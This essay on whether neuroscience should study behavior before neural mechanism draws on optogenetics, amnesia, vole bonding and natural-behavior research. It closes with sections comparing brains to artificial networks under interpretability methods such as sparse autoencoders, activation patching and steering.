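Silencing Nif causes, in Woodward's sense, a finch to sing badly, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that Nif stores or controls part of the song. This supports the third premise of the behavior-first argument, that a causal finding falls short of understanding. However, nobody could have corrected the mistake by listening to the finches more carefully. The team had to compare two kinds of intervention and record from HVC.

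How much a disturbance spreads depends on the method. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers shone light for a fifth of a second on the endings of Nif's fibers inside HVC in four singing finches, and found no measurable effect on the song. Other methods have side effects close to the target. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that light aimed at one spot in a monkey's visual cortex reliably suppressed the neurons there, but also made the responses of untargeted neighbors unstable, raising some and lowering others.

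Other neurons can also take over immediately. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on animals that had learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. The experimenters tagged the cells that had been active in that place, 6 percent of those in one part of the hippocampus, and later inhibited them with light. Previously quiet cells then became active, and the animals lost their preference. The review suggests that the new activity allowed the animals to recode the place as neutral. If so, an explanation of the change would have to include the newly active cells as well as the silenced ones.

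Behavior can also look normal while the brain remains changed. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of finches. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for one to three months and then returned almost to their original form. But single neurons still fired less than normal when the birds were not singing, and one brain rhythm was still unusually strong. Some of these abnormalities appeared only when the birds were not singing, however, so they don't prove that the birds now produced the song differently.

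### How one half of the cortex helps the other

Interventions can also reveal how a circuit is organized. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to remember which movement to make next. While a mouse waits, neurons on both sides of its premotor cortex maintain a pattern of activity that depends on the coming movement. The pattern soon returned when Li and colleagues briefly silenced a large area on one side, but not when they silenced both sides.

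They also cut the corpus callosum, the fibers that connect the two halves of the brain, and found that each side could maintain the activity alone. So each side holds its own copy of the plan, and if one copy is disrupted, the other side can help restore it.

A later study suggests how easily a researcher could miss this. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021), mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and then licked left or right to report where it was. They were right on 83.9 percent of normal trials, and on 77.3 percent when this part of the cortex was silenced on one side for part of the wait. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the silencing reduced their advantage over chance by only about a fifth. Silencing both sides removed the activity that distinguished the two choices, so a researcher who silenced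 only one side might wrongly conclude that this part of the cortex plays a minor role.

The mice also differed. In some, each side kept its information while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left side also wiped out the information on the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. These mice had more trouble recovering from the disturbance. Chen and colleagues suspected that the left side dominated because the pole touched the right whiskers, which send their signals to the left half of the brain. When they trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right side tended to dominate.

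Here intervention uncovered a difference between animals, and a change in the behavioral task helped to explain it. Behavior alone did contain a trace of the difference, because mice whose two sides were better at blocking out corrupted signals also had better short-term memory on normal trials. But nobody could have worked out from a slightly better score that one half of the brain was driving the other. (Similar backup systems emerged in artificial networks that Chen and colleagues trained to withstand disturbances.)

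### Which interventions can scientists interpret?

Jazayeri and Afraz use the mice to illustrate a general problem. They imagine a Martian who wants to understand a clock and has tools that can move every atom in it. Moving atoms at random would teach the Martian very little. The Martian would learn more by turning a whole cogwheel, which means moving the wheel's atoms together while leaving the rest of the clock alone.

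The coordinated activity of a group of neurons can drive a behavior. Jazayeri and Afraz call the set of patterns that such a group produces during a task its intrinsic manifold. Suppose two neurons always fire at about the same rate, sometimes 5 times a second and sometimes 20. Raising both from 5 to 20 keeps them on the manifold, because they sometimes reach that state by themselves. Raising only one produces a state that never normally occurs, so if the animal then behaves strangely, researchers may learn little about how the neurons usually work.

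This also makes negative results hard to interpret. If an experimenter reproduces a natural pattern and the behavior doesn't change, the pattern probably isn't enough to control the behavior. If the experimenter produces an unnatural pattern and the behavior doesn't change, the neurons may be irrelevant, or the experimenter may have failed to engage them in the right way. Jazayeri and Afraz think this failure to engage the neurons explains why silencing one side of the mouse cortex had so little effect. The two sides work together, so silencing one is like pushing on part of a cogwheel while the rest holds it in place.

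Random stimulation is unlikely to produce natural patterns of activity. Suppose an experimenter records 300 neurons whose activity during a task varies along only three independent directions. If stimulation pushes all 300 at random, on average only about 1 percent of the push's squared size will lie along those directions. Most of the push will create combinations of activity that don't occur during the task.

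Some experiments avoid this problem because neurons with similar roles sit together or share a target. Jazayeri and Afraz describe a 2013 study of rats that had to tell sounds apart. Disturbing the auditory cortex in general made the rats less accurate, but stimulating only the neurons that connect it to the striatum shifted their choices in the direction predicted by those neurons' preferred frequencies. This is strong evidence that the neurons' activity contributes to the choice, and close to the test needed in the case of the guessing monkey.

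But the experimenters could make that prediction only because they knew which frequencies the neurons preferred. Mehrdad Jazayeri drew this lesson in the Simons Foundation interview *In Search of the Cogwheels of the Brain*, saying that researchers need thorough, large-scale recordings of what neurons normally do before they perturb the brain. The 2017 paper adds that causal experiments are incomplete without clear hypotheses about how the behavior might change. Interpreting an intervention therefore requires prior knowledge of both neurons and behavior. Jazayeri and Afraz acknowledge that the advice is also hard to follow, because current tools are crude and changing one group of neurons quickly affects others.

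### Does a causal link explain the behavior?

Gomez-Marin, who co-wrote the 2017 critique, accepts that tests of necessity and sufficiency are legitimate but objects to treating the results as explanations. In his example, a scientist activates a circuit in a cat's brain, the cat chases a mouse, and the scientist may call the circuit sufficient. In his view, this means only that activating the circuit was enough for the scientist to reproduce the chase under those conditions. It doesn't show what makes a cat chase mice when nobody is controlling its brain. Similarly, Ölveczky told Scientific American that optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does.

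Almost every cause depends on particular conditions, so this dependence is less of a problem than Gomez-Marin suggests. Striking a match starts a fire only if there is oxygen, but we still say that striking it caused the fire. He is more persuasive when he argues that a causal link leaves a lot unexplained. A full account of the chase would also cover the cat's hunger, its development and the evolutionary history that made cats hunters, and no optogenetic experiment on an adult cat could supply all of that.

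Sometimes the link itself is easy to misread. In *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior*, Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano (2021) describe a mistake that one of them nearly made. The researcher had used a drug to activate certain cells in the hippocampus of mice that had become aggressive in isolation. The mice attacked intruders less, which seemed to show that these cells inhibit aggression. But a chemical marker revealed unusually widespread activity in the hippocampus, of a kind common after seizures. The researcher went back to the videos and saw that some of the mice were having mild seizures during their encounters with intruders. The intervention had reduced aggression, but probably because it caused seizures that interrupted the attacks.

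Lewis and colleagues call the underlying error the fallacy of the converse. If a circuit controls aggression, changing its activity should change aggression, but a circuit doesn't necessarily control aggression just because changing its activity changes aggression. They point out that researchers often explain the same result differently depending on where they intervened. When a manipulation makes an animal freeze less at a signal for a shock, researchers tend to report an effect on memory if they manipulated the hippocampus, and an effect on fear if they manipulated the amygdala, an area associated with emotion.

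Lewis and colleagues recommend mostly behavioral remedies. They want researchers to test animals on several tasks before claiming that a circuit has a specific function, and to watch the animals during experiments. In one of their studies, a sound signaled an electric shock from the floor, and some animals learned to cling to the wall until the sound stopped. Because these animals were motionless, automated software would probably have recorded them as frozen with fear, when they had found a way to escape the shock. This is good support for Krakauer's side, because better control over neurons would not have corrected that error.

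The philosopher John Bickle is more confident about causal links. In *Laser Lights and Designer Drugs* (2020), he examines optogenetics and a related method in which scientists give chosen neurons an artificial receptor and then control them with a drug. Many philosophers describe explanation in neuroscience as nested mechanisms, in which behavior depends on brain systems, brain systems on circuits, and circuits on cells and molecules. Bickle thinks these experiments fit a simpler picture, in which scientists change the activity of specific cells, observe the behavior, and link the two "in a single bound", without first explaining every level in between.

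This seems right as a description of many experiments, but it can go wrong, as it does with the songbirds. Linking silent neurons in Nif directly to a ruined song would be accurate but would leave out HVC, and someone who knew only that link would wrongly expect a finch without Nif to keep singing badly. Bickle could reply that HVC is made of cells too, so the answer is a longer list of cellular causes. That may preserve his reductionism, but it weakens the case for explaining behavior by linking it directly to cells.

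The philosopher Jacqueline Sullivan argued in *Optogenetics, Pluralism, and Progress* (2018) that optogenetics can reveal causal links only to the extent that researchers know how it goes wrong. To learn this, they need to compare it with methods whose errors they understand better and consider the wider neural and behavioral context of the neurons they target. Otchy and colleagues made that kind of comparison between temporary silencing and permanent lesions.

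### Does the need for intervention affect the order?

Krakauer and colleagues had already conceded much of this reply. They write in their abstract that "neural interventions test causality", and they describe the experiment on the vigor of mouse movements as a typical causal intervention. They can accept that only an intervention could have shown what the cells in the striatum do.

The same sentence of the abstract assigns understanding to behavioral work, but intervening on neurons can contribute to understanding too. The discovery that each half of the mouse cortex holds a copy of a plan, and can help restore the other half's copy, not only supports a causal claim about some neurons but also helps explain how a mouse keeps a plan in mind despite disturbances. Behavioral decomposition might have shown that the plan was robust, but not that two copies made it so. Krakauer and colleagues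 could accept this, since they allow findings about neurons to improve ideas about the algorithm, as long as behavioral work comes first.

One argument against putting theory first comes from the history of tools. Colaço and Robins (2023), in *Why have "revolutionary" tools found purchase in memory science?*, discuss Bickle's view that revolutions in neuroscience start with new instruments, while theory lags behind. Optogenetics partly fits this description, since it was not designed to solve a problem about memory. Karl Deisseroth, a psychiatrist who helped develop it, wanted to understand the causes of mental disorders, and an early demonstration used it to change when mice slept and woke.

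But some of the most famous results from optogenetics concern memory. In 2012 and 2013, researchers used light to reactivate cells they had tagged as part of a memory trace. Colaço and Robins argue that optogenetics was useful for this because researchers already divided memory into encoding, storage and retrieval. Without that division, nobody would have thought of using light to switch on a stored memory while bypassing the usual retrieval process. So the use of optogenetics in memory research depended on a theory of memory, even though the tool itself didn't. This supports only a weak form of the behavior-first claim, because separating storage from retrieval takes far less than a detailed study of behavior.

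Researchers need to intervene at some point, but that doesn't show when they should do it. In the research on mice and rats, experimenters trained the animals on a task before they silenced or stimulated any neurons. In small animals, the intervention can come earlier. Jazayeri and Afraz mention a 2014 study of fruit fly larvae in which researchers activated neurons on a large scale and matched specific movements to specific sets of neurons. Sapkal and colleagues also activated neurons in walking flies before they distinguished the two ways a fly stands still.

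Jazayeri and Afraz doubt that such searches would work as well for flexible behavior in larger brains, because there are too many possible interventions. Experimenters who study monkeys need to know something about the behavior and about normal neural activity before they can choose a useful intervention. But they could learn about either first, and the case for intervention gives no reason to prefer one order over the other.

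## Should behavior and mechanism be studied together?

It may be a mistake to study either behavior or mechanism first, because both orders assume that the description of a behavior stays the same while scientists explain it. A discovery about a mechanism can show that researchers have been trying to explain the wrong thing, or have been grouping several things under one name. If this happens often, scientists could not finish describing a behavior before looking at neurons.

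In medicine, for example, doctors long treated dropsy, in which fluid makes the body swell, as a disease in itself. In the 1820s the English physician Richard Bright examined patients after death and found that many had diseased kidneys. Other cases came from failing hearts or livers. Doctors now had several diseases to explain instead of one. They also had a reason to check whether swollen patients had protein in their urine, a sign of kidney disease that most doctors had ignored.

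The 2017 critique borrowed its definition of a mechanism from William Bechtel. He and Robert Richardson called this kind of revision "reconstituting the phenomena." In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), they examined two strategies that biologists use to find mechanisms. Decomposition separates a system into functions or parts, and localization assigns a particular function to a particular part. Both strategies assume that nature is made of separable pieces arranged in levels, which is sometimes false. When a localization fails, the error may be in the anatomy or in the description of what the parts were supposed to do.

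The philosopher Patricia Churchland made a related proposal in *Neurophilosophy* (1986). She wanted theories of the mind and the brain to co-evolve, a term she borrowed from biology, where it describes species that adapt to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, this means taking ideas from any level above or below the question being studied. A psychological concept might turn out to match something in the brain, just as visible light turned out to be electromagnetic radiation. It might need revision, or it might match nothing, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Churchland expected beliefs and desires to match nothing in the brain, a more drastic view than Buzsáki's complaint about inherited terms. A scientist can accept co-evolution without sharing that expectation.

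The encyclopedia also cites an argument by Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale that neuroscientists use psychological criteria when they map the brain. If so, research that starts from the brain's parts already depends partly on psychology.

### How one patient divided memory

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the inner part of both temporal lobes, including a large part of the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. Researchers called the man, Henry Molaison, H.M. until his death in 2008. He had fewer seizures after the surgery but could no longer form lasting memories of events. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that he had an IQ of 112 but scored 67 on a memory scale. The average on both tests was 100. He could repeat a short string of numbers and remember his childhood, but he forgot conversations within minutes.

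Milner later asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Most people are clumsy at this and improve with practice. H.M. improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having tried it before. At first, learned movements seemed as if they might be an exception to amnesia. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire tested other patients with amnesia on reading mirror-reversed words, a skill that involves little learning of movement. The patients improved about as fast as healthy people. Cohen and Squire therefore distinguished declarative memory, for facts and events that a person can report, from procedural memory, for skills.

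The same distinction helped with a puzzle about monkeys. Animals with a damaged hippocampus could still learn which of two objects hid food. But a monkey can learn this over many trials as a habit, so the task may not have tested the kind of memory that H.M. had lost. In 1978 Mortimer Mishkin used a task in which a monkey sees an object once and must later choose a new object instead. Monkeys did badly after losing both the hippocampus and the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Later experiments with this better behavioral test improved the account of the anatomy by showing that removing only the amygdala made little difference to performance, while damage to the cortex next to the hippocampus greatly impaired it.

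A defender of the behavior-first claim could reply that the distinction was not new, since the philosopher Gilbert Ryle had separated "knowing how" from "knowing that" in 1949. But Ryle gave no reason to expect that an operation could remove one and spare the other. Healthy people who practice mirror drawing get better at it and also remember practicing, so it is hard to tell from their behavior whether they are using one kind of memory or two. H.M.'s doctors also did not need a detailed analysis of memory to notice that his was impaired.

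Memory researchers have not settled their categories. *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, a 2017 column from the Association for Psychological Science, discussed a list of components of declarative memory that an expert panel had drawn up for the US National Institute of Mental Health. According to the column, other memory researchers would probably not agree on the list. One component was pattern separation, which experimenters measure by asking people to tell an object they have seen from a similar new one. It was unclear whether this is the opposite of pattern completion, in which a fragment brings back a whole memory, or a separate process. If researchers had to describe memory completely before studying its neural basis, they could not have begun that work.

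### Working in both directions

In 2015 David Badre, Michael Frank and Christopher Moore of Brown University called for an "interactionist" neuroscience in which animal and human studies inform each other. They argued that researchers must link the computations of circuits, which they can often test only in animals, directly to the functions of the human brain. NIH's *Training Program for Interactionist Cognitive Neuroscience (ICoN)* (2024) restates this argument. Krakauer and colleagues cited the 2015 essay to support their own position.

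Brown University's *Interactionism* (2024) recommends using the same methods in different species, training people who are "fluently bilingual" in human and animal research, and treating computation as the common language. The program at Brown trains students to do both kinds of research.

Frank's research on impulsive decisions shows how a computational model can connect behavior and mechanism. In a standard model of a choice between two options, evidence builds up noisily until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person then responds. Let v be the average rate at which evidence builds up and a the distance from the starting point to either threshold. If the noise has a size of 1, the chance of a correct response is 1/(1 + e^(−2va)) and the average decision time is (a/v)·tanh(va). A person may make more mistakes because the evidence is weaker or because the thresholds are lower.

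| Condition | v | a | Correct responses | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Weaker evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Lower threshold | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |

The two kinds of impairment cause the same number of errors, but one makes people slower and the other makes them much faster. A behavioral experiment that measures speed as well as accuracy can therefore tell them apart, though it can't reveal what sets the threshold. In Frank's circuit model, the threshold is set by the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that holds back a response when the options conflict. Frank's laboratory, the LNCC, reports that activity there tracks adjustments of the threshold and that disrupting it lowers the threshold. This would explain why some people with Parkinson's disease become impulsive when surgeons treat them by stimulating this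 structure. Drugs that raise dopamine can also make patients impulsive, but they act differently, so impulsivity has at least two mechanisms.

The behavioral model was already well established when Frank's group connected it to the circuit, so Krakauer could cite this success as support for studying behavior first. The connection to the circuit added a reason to stop treating all impulsive patients alike.

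In practice, findings in one species often do not inform research on others. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience has a species problem* gives the example of the theta rhythm, which is fairly continuous in running rats but comes in short bursts in bats, monkeys and humans. It criticizes researchers for accepting such differences as quirks of a species instead of using them to revise the general theory.

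In *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Psychology Need?*, Parada and Rossi (2018) agreed with the critique that describing and disturbing parts of the brain is not enough. They compared this approach to a time when biologists thought of the cell as a "bag of enzymes" and expected a list of its contents to explain it. But they thought psychology had the opposite weakness, because it had long described and changed behavior without a model of the underlying biology. They wanted psychologists to study "inward-directed" interactions, such as signals between neurons, together with "outward-directed" ones that connect a person to objects, family and society.

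An example from *Neuroscience of Behavior* supports their emphasis on the body and its surroundings. Young babies make stepping movements when held upright, but after a while they stop. They stop because their legs have become too heavy to lift, and the steps return when water carries some of the weight. Someone who studied only brains and behavior might have searched a long time for a newly matured part of the brain that suppresses the steps.

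However, Parada and Rossi's program is so broad that it is hard to see what it rules out. They would measure genes, brain rhythms, heartbeats, movements and social networks, in settings from the laboratory to the psychotherapist's office, and model them all as one system. A researcher with a limited budget still has to decide which of these to measure first.

### Voles, ear molds and the meaning of "natural"

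Froemke thinks that choice is harder because most behaviors have no formal theory to guide an experimenter. Krakauer might answer that this is why scientists should work on behavior. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that a theory doesn't have to be mathematical. Froemke suspects that good theories may become possible only after researchers push animals to their limits in very artificial tests.

One of his favorite experiments is artificial in this way. In 1998 Hofman and two colleagues fitted four adults with silicone molds that slightly changed the shape of their outer ears. People tell left from right mainly by comparing the sound at the two ears, but they judge a sound's height from the way the folds of the outer ear filter it. With the molds in, the volunteers could still locate sounds from side to side but were very poor at judging height. They wore the molds almost continuously for six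 weeks, and their judgment of height gradually recovered without training. When the molds came out, they could immediately locate sounds with their unaltered ears, so the brain had apparently learned a second map of sound without losing the first.

Nobody controlled or tracked what the four people heard during those weeks. Froemke concludes that the study succeeded despite its naturalistic side, because the mold was a simple manipulation and the laboratory tests were rigorous. But the study is an odd case to use against Krakauer, because the experimenters recorded no neurons and learned three things about hearing from behavior alone. It does count against the requirement that a response must matter in an animal's natural life before it deserves study, although a defender could point out that ears change shape as animals grow.

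Froemke's other case is bonding between mates. Sue Carter, Lowell Getz and colleagues noticed that they tended to trap the same pairs of wild prairie voles repeatedly, but usually trapped the closely related montane voles alone. To study this in the laboratory, researchers built a box with three chambers and measured how long a vole huddled with its partner. Years of such tests suggested that bonding depends on oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain.

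In 2023 Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, and the voles still preferred their partners, which seemed to contradict a large literature. The same group then varied how long the voles spent together before the test. After five days, voles with and without the receptor both preferred their partners. After six hours, only the normal voles did.

A test can miss such a difference if it is run too late. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a preference grows with time t as 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is 6 hours in normal voles and 24 hours in voles without the receptor. After six hours together, the normal voles would have reached 63 percent of their full preference and the others 22 percent. After five days, both would be above 99 percent.

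The genetic result led researchers to re-examine the behavioral test. They found that asking whether a vole prefers its partner was too coarse, and that they also had to explain how quickly the preference forms. Froemke adds that bonding isn't the only thing that matters to a vole. Only about half the pups of mothers without the oxytocin receptor survived, probably because of problems with nursing, compared with nearly all the pups of normal mothers. He thinks the 2023 experiment showed the limits of using a simple test to measure a complicated bond, not that voles can do without oxytocin receptors.

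This history partly supports both sides. Biologists noticed the pairs in the wild before anyone looked at oxytocin, which is the order Krakauer recommends. But a change to a gene revealed how important time spent together was to the role of oxytocin, which decades of behavioral testing had not shown.

Froemke does not think that larger enclosures settle what is natural for generalists such as mice. The enclosures may have more dirt and a changing temperature, but they still hold a small group of animals in a built space. How common a behavior is in a given environment is also an imperfect sign of whether it is natural. Rare events such as giving birth can matter more than common ones, and someone with a severe mental illness spends much of the day sleeping, eating and walking around, like anyone else. Froemke would rather judge a behavior by its consequences, above all whether animals survive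 and reproduce.

Froemke cites a study that filmed 81 killifish, which live only months, from adolescence until death. Fish that were inactive for longer periods early in life tended to die sooner, while size and feeding did not predict lifespan. Such results are only correlations, as he says, and death is usually too remote to show whether a particular choice was a good one. Pup survival is more useful because it depends on what a parent does over a few days.

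### The case for natural behavior

The opposing view is that artificial tasks give a false picture of the brain. Nachum Ulanovsky, who records from the brains of flying bats, opens his 2025 book, *Natural Neuroscience*, with a jumping spider that spots a fly. The spider climbs down from its perch and up another branch, picking the right fork several times while leaves move and the fly disappears from sight. When the spider stops, it turns to face the hidden fly. Laboratories that study how animals make sense of a scene usually show them lines, dots or simple patterns on a screen.

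Ulanovsky's main argument is that experiments can control too much. A physicist can learn how temperature and volume affect the pressure of a gas by holding one steady and changing the other, because these causes are separable. In an animal, the causes may be so entangled that holding all but one steady destroys the behavior. He accepts that every experiment needs some control but asks what researchers lose when they have too much. The spider needs to move, remember and choose all at once, so an experiment on any one of these might miss how they work together. Still, the argument shows only that isolating causes can fail, and Hofman's experiment with ear molds changed one thing and worked very well.

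Froemke places Michael Yartsev's 2026 review, *Natural behavior is what you do, not just where you are*, close to the 2017 critique's definition of behavior. The title suggests an answer to the complaint about dirt floors, since an animal might behave naturally in a bare room or unnaturally in a field.

Some behavior is hard to see indoors. The Transmitter's *Wild and free* describes seals that, during REM sleep in the ocean, turned belly up and spiraled slowly down, hundreds of meters below the surface. "You cannot see that in a pool," said Sanguinetti-Scheck, a neuroscientist who studies wild rodents. The discovery needed brain recordings as well as the open sea, because an observer couldn't have told from the sinking alone that a seal was in REM sleep.

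Freer tasks can also change what recordings show. The Simons Foundation (2022) describes experiments in which monkeys hunted for targets while researchers recorded from several brain areas. One area, which specialists had regarded as a processor of visual motion, also carried signals about the task. The neuroscientist Dora Angelaki attributes this to letting the animal's actions affect what it sees next. But researchers have found similar signals in mice doing other tasks, so a task may not have to resemble conditions in the wild to reveal them.

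Letting animals move freely creates new problems. *Neural representation of human experimenters in the bat hippocampus* (2024) reports that neurons in the hippocampus of bats responded strongly to the people in the room, both when the bats were flying and when they were still. Most experimenters don't track their own positions, so they could mistake a response to a person for a response to a place. The philosopher Nedah Nemati says that scientists call an experiment "naturalistic" whether it involves an uncaged monkey, a room built to resemble a habitat or work in the field, and argues that this vagueness leads to contradictory results.

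Krakauer is less strict than his definition of behavior suggests. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that researchers have to use simplified versions of a behavior and hope the results carry over. He described talks that begin with a video of the tennis player Carlos Alcaraz and move on to a mouse balancing on a rotating rod, and called the step between them a very difficult inference. In *Toward a neuroscience of natural behavior*, Cisek and Green (2024) suggest making experiments and theories a little more natural at each stage while keeping the results interpretable. That seems wiser than choosing a side, because a difference between two neighboring stages has fewer possible causes.

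### A method or a truce?

Almost anyone can agree to study behavior and mechanism together, since the phrase doesn't commit them to doing anything differently. Krakauer foresaw this, and he was partly protesting against it when he told The Atlantic, "You can't fly the plane while building it." His remark also points to a real danger, which is that scientists can rescue any theory if they may redescribe a behavior whenever the neural data don't fit the theory. Vanderwolf's defenders did this when they explained theta in a motionless animal by saying the animal was planning to move.

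Unlike "planning to move", which led to no predictions that anyone could check, the revisions in the cases of H.M. and the voles led to predictions about behavior that could have failed. If patients with amnesia had been unable to learn mirror reading, Cohen and Squire would have had to divide memory differently. If voles without the receptor had bonded normally after six hours, the speed of bonding would have explained nothing. A new description of a behavior should have to pass its own behavioral test, whatever prompted it.

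Otto Neurath, a philosopher in the tradition that Churchland followed, compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, and W. V. Quine made the image famous. It fits the history of memory research better than the airplane comparison does. But sailors can replace a plank only while the other planks keep the water out. Similarly, Milner had sound tests of intelligence and memory to rely on. Interpreters of mirror neurons had no test of whether a monkey understood anything, so Krakauer's warning applies to their work.

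Scientific journals can also favor neural work over behavioral work. Ghazanfar told The Atlantic that journals reject behavioral studies for "not having enough neuro" and that every paper has to be "a methodological decathlon." Marina Picciotto, then editor in chief of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, said that behavioral experiments are more relevant to the field if they lead to hypotheses about circuits. Krakauer objected that this meant valuing behavioral work only "as long as it tells us where to stick the electrodes." Behavior and mechanism can be studied together without every paper covering both, as long as somebody has worked out how the results will bear on each other.

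Studying behavior and mechanism together means specifying a behavior in detail, rival algorithms that could produce it, and neural predictions that differ between them. In *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) claim that experiments yield theoretical insight only when they test models of how the brain computes. The case of H.M. is a counterexample, because it transformed the theory of memory without testing such a model. But an explicit model makes it harder to reinterpret a failed prediction afterwards.

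Measuring behavior in detail is easiest in the laboratory. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Neuroscience needs (natural/istic) behavior* (2026) points out that controlled tasks yield reaction times, errors and clear choices, which natural behavior often does not. Newer methods help to some extent. *Neuroscience of Behavior* describes software that divides three-dimensional recordings of moving mice into "syllables" lasting less than a second, without human labels, though researchers still have to find out what the syllables are for.

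Such a study could use the voles, with experimenters first measuring the preference after several periods between six hours and five days. Voles may form bonds through a single process that oxytocin speeds up, or they may have a fast process that needs oxytocin and a slow one that doesn't. Either could produce a late bond in voles without the receptor, so the behavioral results might not decide between them. If there is a single process, much the same brain cells should come to respond differently to a partner and a stranger in all the voles, but later in those without the receptor. If there are two, some of the cells that do this in normal voles after six hours should never do it in voles without the receptor. The second result could also occur because these voles have lacked the receptor since conception and their brains may have developed differently. Blocking the receptor in adults would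 help to rule that out.

This plan is close to the sequence Krakauer described in 2026, but he treats the goal of the behavior as settled before the neural work begins. In the vole study it might not be. If there were evidence for two processes, the experimenters would have to ask whether a vole that huddles with its partner after six hours has formed the same kind of bond as one that does so only after five days. To find out, they would have to go back to behavior, perhaps by separating the pairs for a week and seeing which voles still prefer their partners.

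## Does the order matter when every part of the system can be inspected?

Researchers can often go back to behavior in minutes when they study an artificial neural network, while doing so with voles is slow. In *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer told Rutt, "We've got a new creature to do neuroscience and psychology on." He meant foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of data, such as the language models behind chatbots. If behavior should come first mainly because brains are hard to record and manipulate, the argument should be weaker for these networks.

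### What interpretability researchers do

Interpretability research explains what an artificial neural network does by examining its internal workings. A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce that prediction, the network uses a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These changing numbers are the network's activity, while its weights stay fixed after training.

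Early researchers hoped that each unit, or neuron, would stand for one recognizable thing. Some neurons in image networks seemed to respond to red or to vertical edges, but many responded to several unrelated things. Researchers now often look for features, patterns of activity that appear to stand for one recognizable thing and may involve many neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the hypothesis that networks hold features "in superposition," as directions almost at right angles to one another, which would let a network have more features than neurons.

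Two neurons can hold three features, for example, if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the activity measures 1 along that feature's direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. The network can treat the negative values as zero. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, each measures only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best when few features are active at once.

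A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In a common version, it turns the activity x into a list of feature strengths, f = max(0, Wx + b), and rebuilds the activity as x′ = Df + c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize |x − x′|² + λ·Σf. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example as "the Golden Gate Bridge."

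Researchers can also intervene on a network rather than only record from it. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component to see what changes, much as a neuroscientist silences a group of neurons. Activation patching means copying internal activity from one run of a network into another to see whether the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome." If copying some of the activity from the France run into the Italy run makes the model output "Paris," the copied activity carries information that affects the answer.

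Steering changes a model's output by pushing its activity x along a feature's direction d. The researcher replaces x with x + αd, where α is the strength of the push. If d stands for positive sentiment, the model should write more cheerfully.

### How a network differs from a brain

Chris Olah, who studies how artificial neural networks work inside, wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that he was sometimes struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's. The first advantage he listed was being able to see how every neuron responds to as many stimuli as he liked. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, add that researchers can also record every step of training. They think the main obstacle to a theory of these networks is that they are complex, not that they are hard to observe.

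| | Brain | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Usually a sample of neurons, for a limited time | Every value, for any input |
| Repetition | No two trials are identical | The same input and settings give the same run |
| Intervention | Expensive, often imprecise and sometimes permanent | Cheap, exact and reversible |
| Objective | Scientists infer it from evolution and behavior | Developers write it down |
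| Natural setting | A native habitat, at least for many species | No habitat in which it evolved |

These advantages have limits. To repeat a run exactly, researchers have to fix the random choices a chatbot normally makes among likely words, and even then some hardware introduces tiny differences. Companies often keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders can study only how those models behave.

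Even when each intervention takes little compute, researchers can't test every combination of parts. GPT-2 small, a widely studied 2019 language model, has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. A computer can disable every pair or trio of heads, but there are about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of all sizes.

### Which premises survive full access?

Full access to a system weakens the premise that nobody knows in advance which activity matters. A neuroscientist who puts an electrode in the wrong place may lose months of work, while an interpretability researcher can run the network again and record something else. But the researcher still has to decide what to look for, as Krakauer and colleagues argued about the microprocessor, whose complete recordings contained "an infinite set of potentially interesting patterns."

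A sparse autoencoder shortens the list, but perhaps only to 100,000 features. Labeling them at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work. Researchers can have another language model write the labels, but they then need a way to check them.

Degeneracy remains a problem even when researchers can inspect every part of a system. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small networks trained in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 10 + 5 = 3. The networks arranged the numbers around circles. Some added the two numbers' angles. Others found the midpoint between the two positions and worked out the answer from its direction. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 3 and 5 is in the direction of 4, and doubling 4 gives 8.

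Both kinds of network gave correct answers, so their scores didn't show which algorithm they used. But the midpoint method has trouble with opposite numbers. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, which has no direction, so the network has to use other circles where those numbers aren't opposite. Its confidence in the right answer therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are. A researcher could distinguish the algorithms from behavior by measuring confidence as well as accuracy, but would probably think to do so only after working out how the midpoint method operates.

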